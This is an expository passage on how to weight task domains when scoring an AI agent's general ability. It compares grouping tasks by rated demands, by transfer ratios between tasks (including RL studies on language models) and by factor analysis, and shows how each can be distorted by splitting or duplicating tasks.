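Step 1 left 3,785 questions for Llama-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, on the scale for knowledge of natural sciences. The model answered 62% correctly, and its ability was 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 level-5 questions 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

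The reason is that each level enters the curve as a single success rate. More questions at level 5 make this rate more precise, but the fit gives every level the same weight. (Levels with fewer than 100 questions count for less, so there the number still matters.)

Copying every question at a level leaves ability unchanged, though it doesn't make the rate more precise, because the copies contain no new information. This protection works only if the added questions resemble those already at that level. Suppose a system solves 120 of 200 questions at level 4, or 60%. If someone adds 300 copies of one question that it fails, the rate falls to 120 out of 500, or 24%, and its ability falls too.

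Zhou and colleagues also made a smaller set by thinning out questions with nearly the same ratings. They compared each question with its ten nearest neighbours on the scales, marked it as redundant if the neighbours were very close, and randomly removed 90% of the redundant questions. The remaining 6,179 questions produced nearly the same abilities. This method requires no decision about domains, but it assumes that the ratings capture everything that matters, even though a question about openings and one about endgames could easily have the same 18 ratings.

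Suppose that chess draws mainly on logical reasoning, language on verbal comprehension and navigation on spatial reasoning, and that the abilities of A and B, measured from 0 to 1, equal their scores in the example. Listing chess as three domains adds questions to the logical reasoning scale but no new scale, so the average ability stays at 0.567 for A and 0.600 for B. But if someone splits the logical reasoning scale into one for tactics and one for strategy, and each agent keeps its logical reasoning score on both, the averages become 0.650 for A and 0.525 for B, so splitting scales has the same effect as splitting domains.

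Zhou and colleagues report a profile of abilities without averaging it into one score, so this isn't an error in their work, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a total. Their 18 scales belong to ten broader groups, one containing three scales for metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and another containing all five kinds of knowledge. Knowledge would have 5/18 of the weight, about 28%, in a plain average of the scales, but 10% in a plain average of the groups. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the ratings to choose small sets of test questions, lists only 16 scales, leaving out atypicality and volume.

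Predictive accuracy is one possible criterion for choosing the number of scales. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to predict from the ratings whether a given AI system would answer a question correctly. They measured success by the probability that the model scores a question the system gets right above one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) repeat the test with shorter lists of scales. All four lists in the table include the guessing measure.

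| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.839 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 11 broad ones | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| The six most useful | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and guessing only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

The ratings predict well. A language model that the team trained on the text of the questions predicted equally well on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new ones. Two older ways of classifying tasks, including Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals, did much worse than the scales. Comparing predictions can therefore show that one set of scales is better than another. But sets of 6, 11 and 19 ratings predict almost equally well, especially on new benchmarks, even though they would give knowledge quite different weights.

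Zhou and colleagues also test whether two scales are distinct by asking whether one could write a question that rates high on one and low on the other. This rules out scales that differ only in name, but it doesn't limit how finely one can divide them, since a chess question can require a lot of opening theory and no endgame technique.

### Dependence on vocabulary

Grouping tasks by structure involves counting what they have in common, whether one rates their demands or compares their descriptions. The main objection is that the count depends on the vocabulary used to describe the tasks. The supplement to the general scales acknowledges a version of this objection by calling all taxonomies "culture-laden".

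The physicist Satosi Watanabe gave the objection a mathematical form in 1969. His ugly duckling theorem states that every pair of different objects has the same number of properties in common, if all possible properties count equally. By that count, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

The proof is a matter of counting. Take two chess endgames, E₁ and E₂, and a translation task, T. A property divides these three tasks into those that have it and those that don't, so for this purpose a property is just a set of tasks. There are eight sets:

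- the empty set
- {E₁}, {E₂} and {T}
- {E₁, E₂}, {E₁, T} and {E₂, T}
- {E₁, E₂, T}

The two endgames share two properties, {E₁, E₂} and {E₁, E₂, T}. The first endgame and the translation task also share two, {E₁, T} and {E₁, E₂, T}. A group of n tasks has 2ⁿ subsets, and any two tasks appear together in a quarter of them.

As Watanabe points out, similarity appears only after someone has decided that some properties count more than others. Calling {E₁, E₂} a real property (being a chess task) and {E₁, T} an arbitrary collection already makes such a decision, and choosing weights for properties is no easier than choosing weights for domains.

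Using a short list of sensible features doesn't help, because an equally expressive list can reverse the result, as the philosopher David Miller showed in the 1970s. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy, and two forecasts get it wrong. Call the weather Minnesotan if it is both hot and rainy, or neither, and Arizonan if it is both hot and windy, or neither.

| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Minnesotan | Arizonan |
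|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| First forecast | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Second forecast | no | no | no | yes | yes |

When the forecasts are stated in terms of hot, rainy and windy, the first has one mistake and the second has three, so the first looks closer to the truth. When they are stated in terms of hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, the first has three and the second has one. Both vocabularies can describe every possible kind of weather, and each forecast means the same thing in both.

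The same trick works on tasks, which can be described by whether they use a board, have an opponent and have a time limit. Speed chess has all three features, a timed debate lacks only the board, and an essay written alone at leisure has none of them, so the debate is closer to chess than the essay is. An evaluator could replace the last two features with "has both a board and an opponent, or neither" and "has both a board and a time limit, or neither". Chess would still have all three, but the debate would have none and the essay two, so the evaluator would group the essay with chess. Psychologists make a related choice when they rotate the factors behind a set of test results.

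### Natural properties and program length

The obvious reply is that "Minnesotan", unlike "rainy", is a contrived property. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties are more natural than others, and that things resemble each other by sharing the natural ones. On this view, one vocabulary is better, and the theorem's error is to count every set equally.

Logic alone can't show which properties are natural. If one starts from "hot" and "rainy", "Minnesotan" weather has to be defined as weather that is either both hot and rainy or neither, but if one starts from "hot" and "Minnesotan", "rainy" needs an equally long definition. Better evidence that "rainy" is natural is that rain has physical causes and effects of its own. For tasks, the best evidence of this kind is probably predictive success, which the general scales have to some degree. It would be surprising if a contrived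 list predicted new tasks equally well. But natural properties can be broad or narrow, so even if logical reasoning and knowledge are natural, that doesn't settle whether knowledge is one property or five.

The other reply is that program length avoids the problem, because changing the vocabulary, like changing the reference machine, alters the length by at most a constant. For vocabularies, the constant is the length of the definitions that translate one into the other. Li and colleagues rely on this when they treat K as an objective quantity. The reply also partly answers Watanabe, because when there are many tasks, most sets have no description shorter than a list of their members, so one can give more weight to the few that do.

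How much this helps depends on the size of the constant relative to the length of the descriptions. If a change of vocabulary can add up to 20 bits to any description, each further chess task in the earlier illustration might add 30 bits instead of 10. Chess would then have 160 of 360 bits, a weight of 0.444, and A would lead by 0.622 to 0.550 instead of by a very small margin. If every description were a thousand times longer, the same 20 bits would change the weight of chess by only about 0.0001. Longer descriptions don't protect Legg and Hutter's weights in this way, because those weights have the constant in the exponent.

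The reply is therefore strong for tasks with long descriptions, such as full programs for their environments, and weak for tasks described by short lists of features. Miller's two vocabularies differ by definitions of only a few bits, but the weather reports are just three bits long, so the constant can determine the result.

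## Grouping tasks by transfer

Rewording two tasks can make them look more or less alike, but it doesn't change how much practice at one helps an agent with the other. Transfer, the improvement on one task that comes from learning another, therefore seems a better basis for grouping tasks into domains than any description of them. Chess endgames and middlegames belong in one domain if an agent that has learned endgames barely needs to study middlegames. Chess and navigation are separate domains if years of chess don't improve the agent's navigation. The earlier example of reasoning about blue cars and red cars relied on the same test.

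### A ratio for transfer

Some tasks are easier to improve at than others, so the gain from indirect training needs something to compare it with. The obvious choice is the gain from training on the task itself:

transfer ratio from i to j = gain on j from training on i ÷ gain on j from training on j

A ratio of 1 means training on i improves performance on j as much as training on j directly. A ratio of 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative ratio means it hurts.

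The next table gives invented ratios for five tasks. Each row is the task a learner trained on, and each column is the task we then test.

| Trained on | Openings | Middlegames | Endgames | Language | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openings | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Middlegames | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Endgames | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Language | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
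| Navigation | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Suppose two tasks share a domain if the ratio is at least 0.5 in both directions. The three chess tasks then form one domain, and language and navigation each form their own. With a weight of 1/3 for each domain, A scores 0.567 and B scores 0.600. Listing openings, middlegames and endgames separately can't change these scores, because only the ratios determine the domains.

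Grouping tasks by transfer also reduces the effect of adding copies of a task. A learner that notices the symmetry would have a ratio near 1 between ordinary and mirrored endgames, so the mirrored ones would join the chess domain without raising its weight. Endgames would still count twice within the domain. If A scores 1.0 on openings, 0.9 on middlegames and 0.8 on both kinds of endgame, adding the mirrored endgames lowers its chess average from 0.9 to 0.875.

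### Transfer between vision tasks

The best-known experiments used vision networks that are long out of date, but the results show what it takes to fill in such a table with real numbers. For *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) collected 4 million images from about 600 buildings and annotated each image for all 26 vision tasks they studied, including finding edges, estimating depth and classifying scenes.

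They first trained a separate network for each task. Then they froze the part of the network that turns an image into an internal representation, and trained a small second network to solve a different task from that representation. If the second network did well with little data, the first task had transferred. Training about 3,000 of these second networks, some of which combined several source tasks, took 47,886 GPU hours.

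Errors in depth estimation and scene classification have different units, so Zamir and colleagues compared source tasks in pairs. For each target task, they counted how often one source gave a better result than another on the same image, and converted these win rates into a share for each source. The shares for a target sum to 1, so adding a copy of one source lowers the shares of all the others.

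They then arranged the tasks in a tree, grouping those that were useful for the same targets. Two-dimensional, three-dimensional, geometric and semantic tasks ended up on separate branches, much as one would expect. The results barely changed when they varied the amount of transfer training data by a factor of 16 or the size of the networks by a factor of 4. But two tasks that help the same targets don't necessarily help each other, so the tree isn't quite a grouping by transfer ratio.

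Measuring transfer directly between every pair of tasks becomes impractical when there are many tasks. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) compares the representations inside the trained networks instead of measuring transfer. In *Task2Vec*, Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019) used only one reference network, called a probe. For each of 1,460 classification tasks, such as telling species of rodents apart or recognising denim, they retrained the probe's last layer and measured how sensitive its outputs were to each of its filters. Two tasks are close if they depend on the same filters.

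They tested this by using it to choose a specialised network as the starting point for a new task. On 50 tasks about identifying species, choosing the specialist from the most similar task gave an error 43% higher than the best available choice. Always using the same general-purpose network was better, at 30%. The method worked well only after they adjusted the distance to favour complex source tasks:

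adjusted distance from a to b = distance(a, b) − 0.15 × distance(a, trivial task)

This brought the excess error down to 10%. On a more varied set of tasks, similarity alone did beat the general-purpose network, but the adjustment again improved the result. A similar task can be poor preparation if it is too simple, so grouping tasks by similarity may produce different domains from grouping them by transfer. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) still uses Task2Vec to predict which tasks are useful preparation for others, and finds that a version that requires less computation ranks them better.

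### Transfer as shared program length

*Transfer Learning using Kolmogorov Complexity* (Mahmud and Ray, 2007) defines how related two tasks are by applying conditional program length to their solutions instead of their descriptions. If the program h′ solves an old task and the program h solves a new one, the tasks are related to the extent that K(h given h′) is small.

Their ideal learner starts with a weight of 2^(−K(h given h′)) on each candidate solution h, so it first tries solutions that resemble the old one, h′. They prove that no reasonable transfer method can improve on its error bound by more than a constant. The program that produces h can always ignore h′, so K(h given h′) is never much larger than K(h), and learning from an unrelated task can't do much harm. *On Universal Transfer Learning* (Mahmud, 2007) develops the theory further.

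Since nobody can compute K, they approximated it for decision trees, which classify a case through a series of tests. They measured the information that a new tree adds by counting the nodes that don't overlap with the old tree. Transfer reduced the error in all twelve experiments on eight standard databases, even between databases with no obvious connection.

Mahmud and Ray's results on an *E. coli* database show a problem with using transfer to find domains. Training on 20% of the data gave an error of 20.6%, and training on 80% gave 9.8%. When they used the smaller sample and added trees from another database, the error was 11.3% with yeast data, 10.2% with German credit records and 9.7% with breast cancer data. If we treat the improvement from 20.6% to 9.8% as the gain from direct training, the transfer ratios are 0.86, 0.96 and 1.01. By this standard, the *E. coli* task would be grouped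 with credit records before yeast.

This is probably because the overlap counts the positions of nodes and ignores the questions at those nodes. The learner may have learned a useful size and shape for its trees without learning anything specific to credit or cancer. This is real transfer, but it comes from a general tendency of the learner that can link almost any two tasks.

### Mathematics, code and language models

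Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. The model tries many solutions, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems from one field at a time and tested it on four fields. The table shows transfer ratios calculated for this report from the gains they published.

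| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Science | 0.81 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Logic | 0.94 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Puzzles | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

Training on logic raised the mathematics score by 24.2 percentage points, almost as much as the 25.7 points from training on mathematics itself. Training on other domains barely raised the logic or puzzle scores. Ratios between these gains are rough, since the same untrained model scored from 36.4% to 41.8% on mathematics at the start of the four runs.

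The ratios also depend on how much direct training raises scores. Mathematics training added 9 points to both science and logic, but the ratios are 0.33 and 0.12 because direct training added 27 points on science and 77 on logic. The logic problems were all of one type, in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth, and direct training raised the model's score to 98%. On a more varied logic test, direct training would probably have added fewer points, and the ratios would have been higher.

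Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 models that other developers had trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other fields, and the training method was the best predictor of whether the gains carried over. To test this, Huan and colleagues trained two versions of a Qwen model on the same mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating another model's worked solutions. The original model scored 29.7% on coding. Reinforcement learning raised this to 40.6%, while imitation lowered it to 21.9% and also reduced the model's score for following instructions from 69.2% to 42.3%.

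A transferability index summarises such results by dividing the average relative gain on other benchmarks by the average relative gain in mathematics. The version trained by reinforcement learning has an index of 80% for other kinds of reasoning. Most of this comes from a single planning benchmark, on which its score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that benchmark, the index would be about 15%. Such an average can't be used to decide how to count tasks, because its value depends on which tasks are included.

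### Transfer in people

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, to similar tasks, from far transfer, to very different ones. *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pooled studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren. On average, the lessons improved other skills by about a third of a standard deviation. But hardly any of the studies compared chess with another new activity, so the benefit could have come from the novelty and the extra attention.

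*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses of training in working memory, music, chess and video games. Memory training improved performance on similar memory tests. The average effect on dissimilar tasks, called far transfer, was zero after accounting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

These findings support treating chess, language and navigation as separate domains for human learners. They might also support a much longer list of domains, since people who practise one skill often improve at little else. However, most training programmes are short, so they provide less evidence about what years of schooling might do.

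### Unequal directions

Transfer often works better in one direction than in the other. Zamir and colleagues found that learning to estimate which way a surface faces was better preparation for estimating depth than the reverse, even though a surface's direction can be calculated from the depth of its points. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry between open-ended chat and tasks with checkable answers. Training on chat prompts, with another model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and code almost as much as mathematics training did. Rewarding only checkable answers soon stopped improving chat, whichever prompts were used.

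Since two tasks are either in the same domain or not, an evaluator has to turn two ratios into one decision. With a cut-off of 0.5, the language model results allow several answers:

- If both ratios have to pass, mathematics, science, logic and puzzles are four domains.
- If one is enough, they are all one domain, because training on any of the others transfers to mathematics.
- If the average has to pass, mathematics belongs with science (0.57) and with logic (0.53), but science and logic don't belong together (0.27).

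Zamir and colleagues aimed instead to solve many tasks with little data, and their method keeps the directions of transfer. It picks a limited number of tasks to train from scratch and learns the rest by transfer. For two such tasks in the table above, the best choice is logic and puzzles. Mathematics then goes with logic (0.94) and science with puzzles (0.68).

An evaluator could call these two groups domains, but would have had to choose the number of groups. Someone also has to weight the tasks before the method can group them, because Zamir and colleagues multiply the transfer to each target task by an importance that the user supplies.

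### Chains of tasks

The third option above leaves mathematics in the middle of a chain. Chains cause problems for cut-offs here, as they do when an evaluator groups tasks by their descriptions.

Suppose the running example also includes a board puzzle in which the agent has to find a route across a grid. The puzzle has a transfer ratio of 0.8 with both chess and navigation, in both directions. The ratio between chess and navigation is only 0.1, and language has a ratio of 0.1 with every other task. A scores 0.65 on the puzzle and B scores 0.50. All domains have equal weight, as do all tasks within a domain.

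| Domains besides language | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, puzzle and navigation together | 0.525 | 0.650 |
| Chess with the puzzle; navigation | 0.525 | 0.633 |
| Chess; navigation with the puzzle | 0.608 | 0.567 |
| All three separate | 0.588 | 0.575 |

Any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.8 links the puzzle to both chess and navigation. If a chain of links is enough to form a domain, all three tasks are grouped together, although learning chess hardly helps with navigation, or the reverse. If every pair within a domain has to meet the cut-off, the puzzle can join only chess or navigation. The ratios don't favour either option, but the choice determines which agent ranks higher. A cut-off above 0.8 separates all three tasks and puts agent A narrowly ahead.

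Before we added the puzzle, B led 0.600 to 0.567. A single new task can therefore merge two domains or reverse a ranking, even if it doesn't duplicate an existing task.

Learning the tasks in sequence may not close the gap either. Zamir and colleagues tested whether an intermediate task could help one vision task transfer to another, and it almost never made a difference. An evaluator can avoid the cut-off by treating the ratios as degrees of similarity and letting similar tasks share weight, without forming domains.

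### Whose transfer counts

A transfer ratio depends on the learner as well as the pair of tasks, so an agent that generalizes better has fewer domains. A program that memorizes answers gains nothing on one endgame from training on another, so each task is its own domain. For a learner that discovers general principles of planning, chess and navigation might be a single domain.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, by reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, so its earlier training may matter as much as its design.

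Cheng and colleagues explain such differences with a simplified model in which reinforcement learning changes how often a language model uses the strategies it already has. Suppose there are four strategies. Mathematics training favours the first two, while a new task requires the second or the third.

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 | Strategy 4 | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
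| First learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Second learner | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The first four columns of numbers show how often each learner uses each strategy before training. Training removes the last two strategies and keeps the relative frequencies of the others. The first learner then uses strategy 2 in 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 80% of cases, and the second in 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 20%. The two learners began with the same success rate and had the same training, but the transfer is positive for one and negative for the other.

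Some evidence supports this account. On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question in Qwen's answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But about 13% of the answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the 16 answers sampled before training. These strategies may have been rare rather than new, so the result doesn't show whether training can add strategies.

Transfer between two domains can change sign as a single model learns. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, training on mathematics raised an untrained model's science score by 9 points, but lowered the score by 13 points when the model had already trained on science.

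Comparing agents would be a problem if each had its own list of domains. Suppose language and navigation form one domain for A, while chess and navigation form one for B. A leads by 0.650 to 0.525 on A's list, and B leads by the same scores on B's list. If each agent is scored on its own list, they tie at 0.650.

The natural solution is to choose one reference learner before testing any agents, as Achille and colleagues did with their probe network, so that A and B have the same domains. An agent that generalizes well isn't penalized, because it gets credit in several domains for something it had to learn only once.

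The choice of reference learner is as arbitrary as the choice of reference machine behind Legg and Hutter's weights, but it can be tested. Achille and colleagues compared probes by how well they predicted which specialised network would do best. On the species tasks, choices based on VGG, an older design, had 38% more error than the best possible choices, compared with about 10% for two newer designs, ResNet and DenseNet. However, the specialised networks were also ResNets, which may have given the ResNet probe an advantage. How good a reference learner is may therefore depend on the kind of agent.

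### Shared training data

Skill can also appear to transfer between two tasks because of the material a learner studies. If chess lessons consist of long written commentaries, a learner may improve at language by reading them, even if playing chess and using language have nothing in common.

This is hard to rule out for language models, which read enormous amounts of text before anyone trains them on a particular field. Yang and colleagues suspect that their model had already seen a lot of mathematics. Training on logic or puzzles might then have helped it use what it knew, so the ratio of 0.94 from logic to mathematics may reflect the earlier text more than how the two fields are related.

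The same doubt applies to a result in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026). Further training on puzzles alone raised a language model's ceiling on hard mathematics problems from 16% to 36%. This training included no mathematics problems, but the result doesn't show what the model had learned before it.

Zamir and colleagues used the same images for all 26 tasks, so differences between images couldn't explain why some tasks transferred better than others. A comparable experiment with language models would require training them from scratch on text whose contents the researchers control.

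### Measuring the mapping itself

If transfer depends so much on the learner, one could measure it instead of using it to define domains. A reader suggested this in a comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 post on efficient cross-domain optimization. An agent crosses domains by finding a method that works in domain A, mapping A to domain B, and using the mapping to apply the method in B. The reader thought the mapping was the essential step, and asked whether being cross-domain just meant being efficient at "mapping between domains".

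The number game from the previous section would make a good test, since it maps exactly onto noughts and crosses. An agent that plays noughts and crosses well and notices the connection can play the number game well at once. Ordinary scores don't reveal this ability. B's scores of 0.8 on language and 0.7 on navigation could come from one method it carried over, or from two it learned separately.

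The reader proposed several ways to measure the ability, including the greatest distance between domains that an agent can bridge and the number of mappings it can find. The first requires a distance between domains, which the evaluator already lacked. The second depends on the list of domains. Chess, language and navigation have six possible mappings between them, counting each direction separately. Splitting chess into three domains raises the total to twenty, including six between parts of chess. An agent that can transfer skills only between parts of chess would go from 0 out of 6 to 6 out of 20.

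One could instead draw two tasks at random from a base measure and test whether the agent can transfer its skill from one to the other. As with other scores that use a base measure, regrouping the tasks would not change the result, but adding copies of a task still could.

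## Grouping tasks by shared abilities

Measuring transfer requires training a learner again for every pair of tasks, whereas factor analysis requires only the results of many agents on the same tests. If agents that play chess openings well nearly always play endgames well too, the two tests probably depend on the same ability. An evaluator could then weight abilities instead of domains.

### From correlations to factors

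The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each agent and a column for each test, and calculates the correlation between every pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means scores on two tests rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Among people, tests of mental ability almost always correlate positively. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this more than a century ago and explained it by a general factor, called g.

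A factor is an unobserved quantity that is supposed to explain why tests correlate. With a single factor and scores in standard units, the model is

score on a test = loading × factor + a part specific to that test

A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If the tests' specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, if tests of chess, language and navigation all correlate with each other at 0.3, a loading of √0.3, or about 0.55, for each test reproduces all three correlations.

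Principal component analysis, a simpler method related to factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from agent to agent, with the squared weights fixed to sum to 1. Many researchers use this sum, called the first principal component, as an estimate of g. Its weights are easy to check by multiplying one test's correlation with each test in the set, including its correlation of 1 with itself, by that second test's weight and adding the products. The total must be proportional to the first test's weight, with the same ratio for every test.

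For three tests that correlate at 0.3, equal weights pass this check, because each test gives 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 makes each one 1/3. If scores on the three tests have the same spread in the population, we can apply these weights directly to the running example. A then scores 0.567 and B scores 0.600, as in a plain average.

### What happens when chess becomes three tests

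Now replace the chess test with three chess tests that correlate at 0.9 with each other and at 0.3 with language and navigation. Try a weight of 2 for each chess test and 1 for each of the others:

- A chess test gives 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 6.2.
- Language gives 3 × (0.3 × 2) + 1 + 0.3 = 3.1, and so does navigation.

The results are in the ratio 2 to 1, so these are the right weights. Chess has 6 of the 8 units, or 75%, compared with 60% in a plain average of the five tests. The table shows how this share grows as chess tests are added.

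| Number of chess tests | Weight of chess in a plain average | Weight of chess in the component | Agent A on the component | Agent B on the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.567 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.618 | 0.709 | 0.472 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.775 | 0.413 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.930 | 0.865 | 0.331 |

A plain average counts each chess test once. The component also gives the chess tests extra weight because they correlate with each other, so splitting affects it more than it affects the average.

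The problem gets worse if we instead fit one common factor. For the five tests, the best-fitting loadings are about 0.94 for each chess test and 0.34 for language and navigation. The usual estimate of an agent's score on the factor gives less weight to tests with a large specific part, because that part counts as noise in the model. The three chess tests nearly duplicate each other, so they appear to have almost no noise. Together they get about 97% of the weight, so the score mostly measures chess, even though it is meant to measure a general ability.

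Raymond Cattell, who developed the distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence, used the term "bloated specific" for a narrow skill that looks broad because a battery contains many similar tests of it. Correlations alone don't reveal a bloated specific. Scores on three chess tests may correlate because chess is an important ability or because the tests contain nearly the same questions in different words, and the correlations could be identical in both cases. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) analysed 17 tests from an extended version of the Hawaii Battery and found five factors, one of which was visual memory. That factor may be a bloated specific, because the battery tests recall of the same pictures twice, immediately and after a delay.

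Researchers often use the methods most vulnerable to this. *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, a master's thesis (Major, 2010), cites a survey of 98 articles on cognitive tests. Researchers took the first principal component as the general factor in 27 of the 55 exploratory analyses, and used a method that fits narrower factors first and then derives a general factor from them in only five.

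### Group factors first

The standard remedy is to find a group factor for each set of closely related tests, such as one for the three chess tests, and then analyse the correlations between the group factors as if they were tests. Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues say in *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?* (2013) that a general factor found from these correlations should correct for having too many tests of one ability and too few of another.

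In the running example, each chess test has a loading of √0.9 = 0.949 on the chess factor. The chess factor's correlation with language is 0.3 ÷ 0.949 = 0.316, slightly higher than any single chess test's, because the factor excludes what is specific to each test. Language and navigation have one test each, so each test stands for its own group. The general factor has loadings of 0.577 for chess and 0.548 for each of the other two. Weights proportional to these loadings give chess 0.345, and B again leads, 0.595 to 0.573.

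Adding more chess tests with the same correlations would not change these numbers. A hundred of them would still define one chess factor, and its correlation with language would still be 0.316. Nobody has to recognize the tests as copies in advance, because the tests can be grouped by their correlations.

This works only if chess remains one group. Suppose an evaluator writes several tests each for openings, middlegames and endgames, and the analysis produces a separate factor for each. If these factors correlate at 0.9 with each other and at 0.3 with language and navigation, the five factors have the same correlations as the five tests earlier. The first principal component of the factors again gives chess 75% of the weight. The analyst could add a single chess factor above the three, but would first have to decide that chess needs one.

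Both the data and the analyst's judgement influence such decisions. Johnson and colleagues tried several numbers of factors for two of their batteries and chose solutions that fitted closely and were easy to interpret. For the third, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, they adopted three factors that other researchers accepted. For the first battery, they found as many factors as the test's developers had found in an earlier analysis, excluding one of the developers' factors that depended mainly on tests Johnson and colleagues had left out. However, the factors had different contents. For example, the earlier analysis had no separate verbal factor.

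The choice of tests also affects which factors appear. An earlier analysis of the Hawaii Battery found four factors, including one for speed. Johnson and colleagues left out one of the main speed tests, and the speed factor disappeared. They also added a second test of fluency (producing many ideas quickly) and a test of matching identical pictures, and each addition helped produce a new factor. An evaluator who adds tests of a neglected skill can therefore create a new group with its own weight.

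Theories of intelligence also differ on the groups. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory offers one set, and Major uses another, which places eight abilities under three broader ones (verbal, perceptual and image rotation). Identifying a factor without further assumptions takes at least three tests, so ten broad abilities require thirty, far more than most batteries have. Major cites research showing that test publishers have claimed to measure more and more factors over the years without adding tests to match. Researchers found fewer factors in the same batteries when they used stricter rules for counting.

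Even when evaluators agree on how to group tests, the weights may depend on whether they are based on the loadings of single tests or of groups. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) describe this as a paradox in *More than "just 1 g"?*. Vocabulary and other knowledge tests tend to have the highest g loadings among single tests, but reasoning has the highest loading among group factors and is often statistically indistinguishable from g. Weighting tests by their loadings therefore favours knowledge, while weighting groups by theirs favours reasoning.

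Major reports that two research teams thought reasoning tests are narrow tasks with a lot of specific variation, so knowledge tests account for most of what the tests in a battery have in common. If this explains the weights, rather than an excess of verbal tests, removing duplicate tests would not fix them.

### Rotation

When there are two or more factors, an analyst must also choose which set of factors to describe the data with. Suppose two independent abilities, planning and memory, explain the correlations between the three tests. The first two columns of numbers below are invented loadings on these abilities. The last two describe the same data with different factors, which an analyst might call general ability and a leaning towards planning over memory.

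| | Planning | Memory | General ability | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Language | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.64 | −0.49 |
| Navigation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

The correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. In the first description, the correlation between chess and language is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16. In the second, it is 0.64 × 0.64 − 0.49 × 0.49, which is also 0.16 apart from rounding. The other correlations agree too, so no test results could support one description over the other.

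Geometrically, each test is a point whose coordinates are its loadings, and the second description only turns the axes by 45 degrees. Any other angle would fit equally well. The new factors are

general ability = (planning + memory) ÷ √2

leaning = (planning − memory) ÷ √2

An evaluator who gives planning and memory equal weight gets an even mixture of the two. But adding general ability and leaning with equal weight gives √2 × planning, because memory cancels out. The score produced by the rule "weight all factors equally" therefore depends on which pair of factors the evaluator uses to describe the same abilities.

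Analysts usually prefer a rotation in which each test loads highly on one factor and weakly on the rest, because such factors are easier to name. This preference is sensible, but it is no more neutral than choosing "rainy" over "Minnesotan" to describe the weather. The resulting rotation also depends on which tests are in the battery, because a cluster of similar tests pulls an axis towards itself.

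In *Factor Analysis as a Research Technique in Psychology*, Ferrando and Anguiano-Carrasco list rotation among the decisions a researcher has to make. They blame many problems on "Little Jiffy", a standard recipe that combines principal components with an automatic rotation and a rule for how many components to keep. The rule keeps every component with a variance greater than 1, the variance of a single test. In the example with three chess tests, the first component has a variance of 3.1 and the second has exactly 1.0, so the rule keeps only the first, which is 75% chess. It would keep two components if the chess tests correlated at 0.91 instead of 0.90.

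### Changing the battery

Rotation leaves open which narrower factors to use, but psychologists could still agree on g if every reasonable battery produced the same one. But according to Johnson and Bouchard (2005), Cattell and his student John Horn rejected general intelligence mainly because they expected the general factor to vary from one battery to another.

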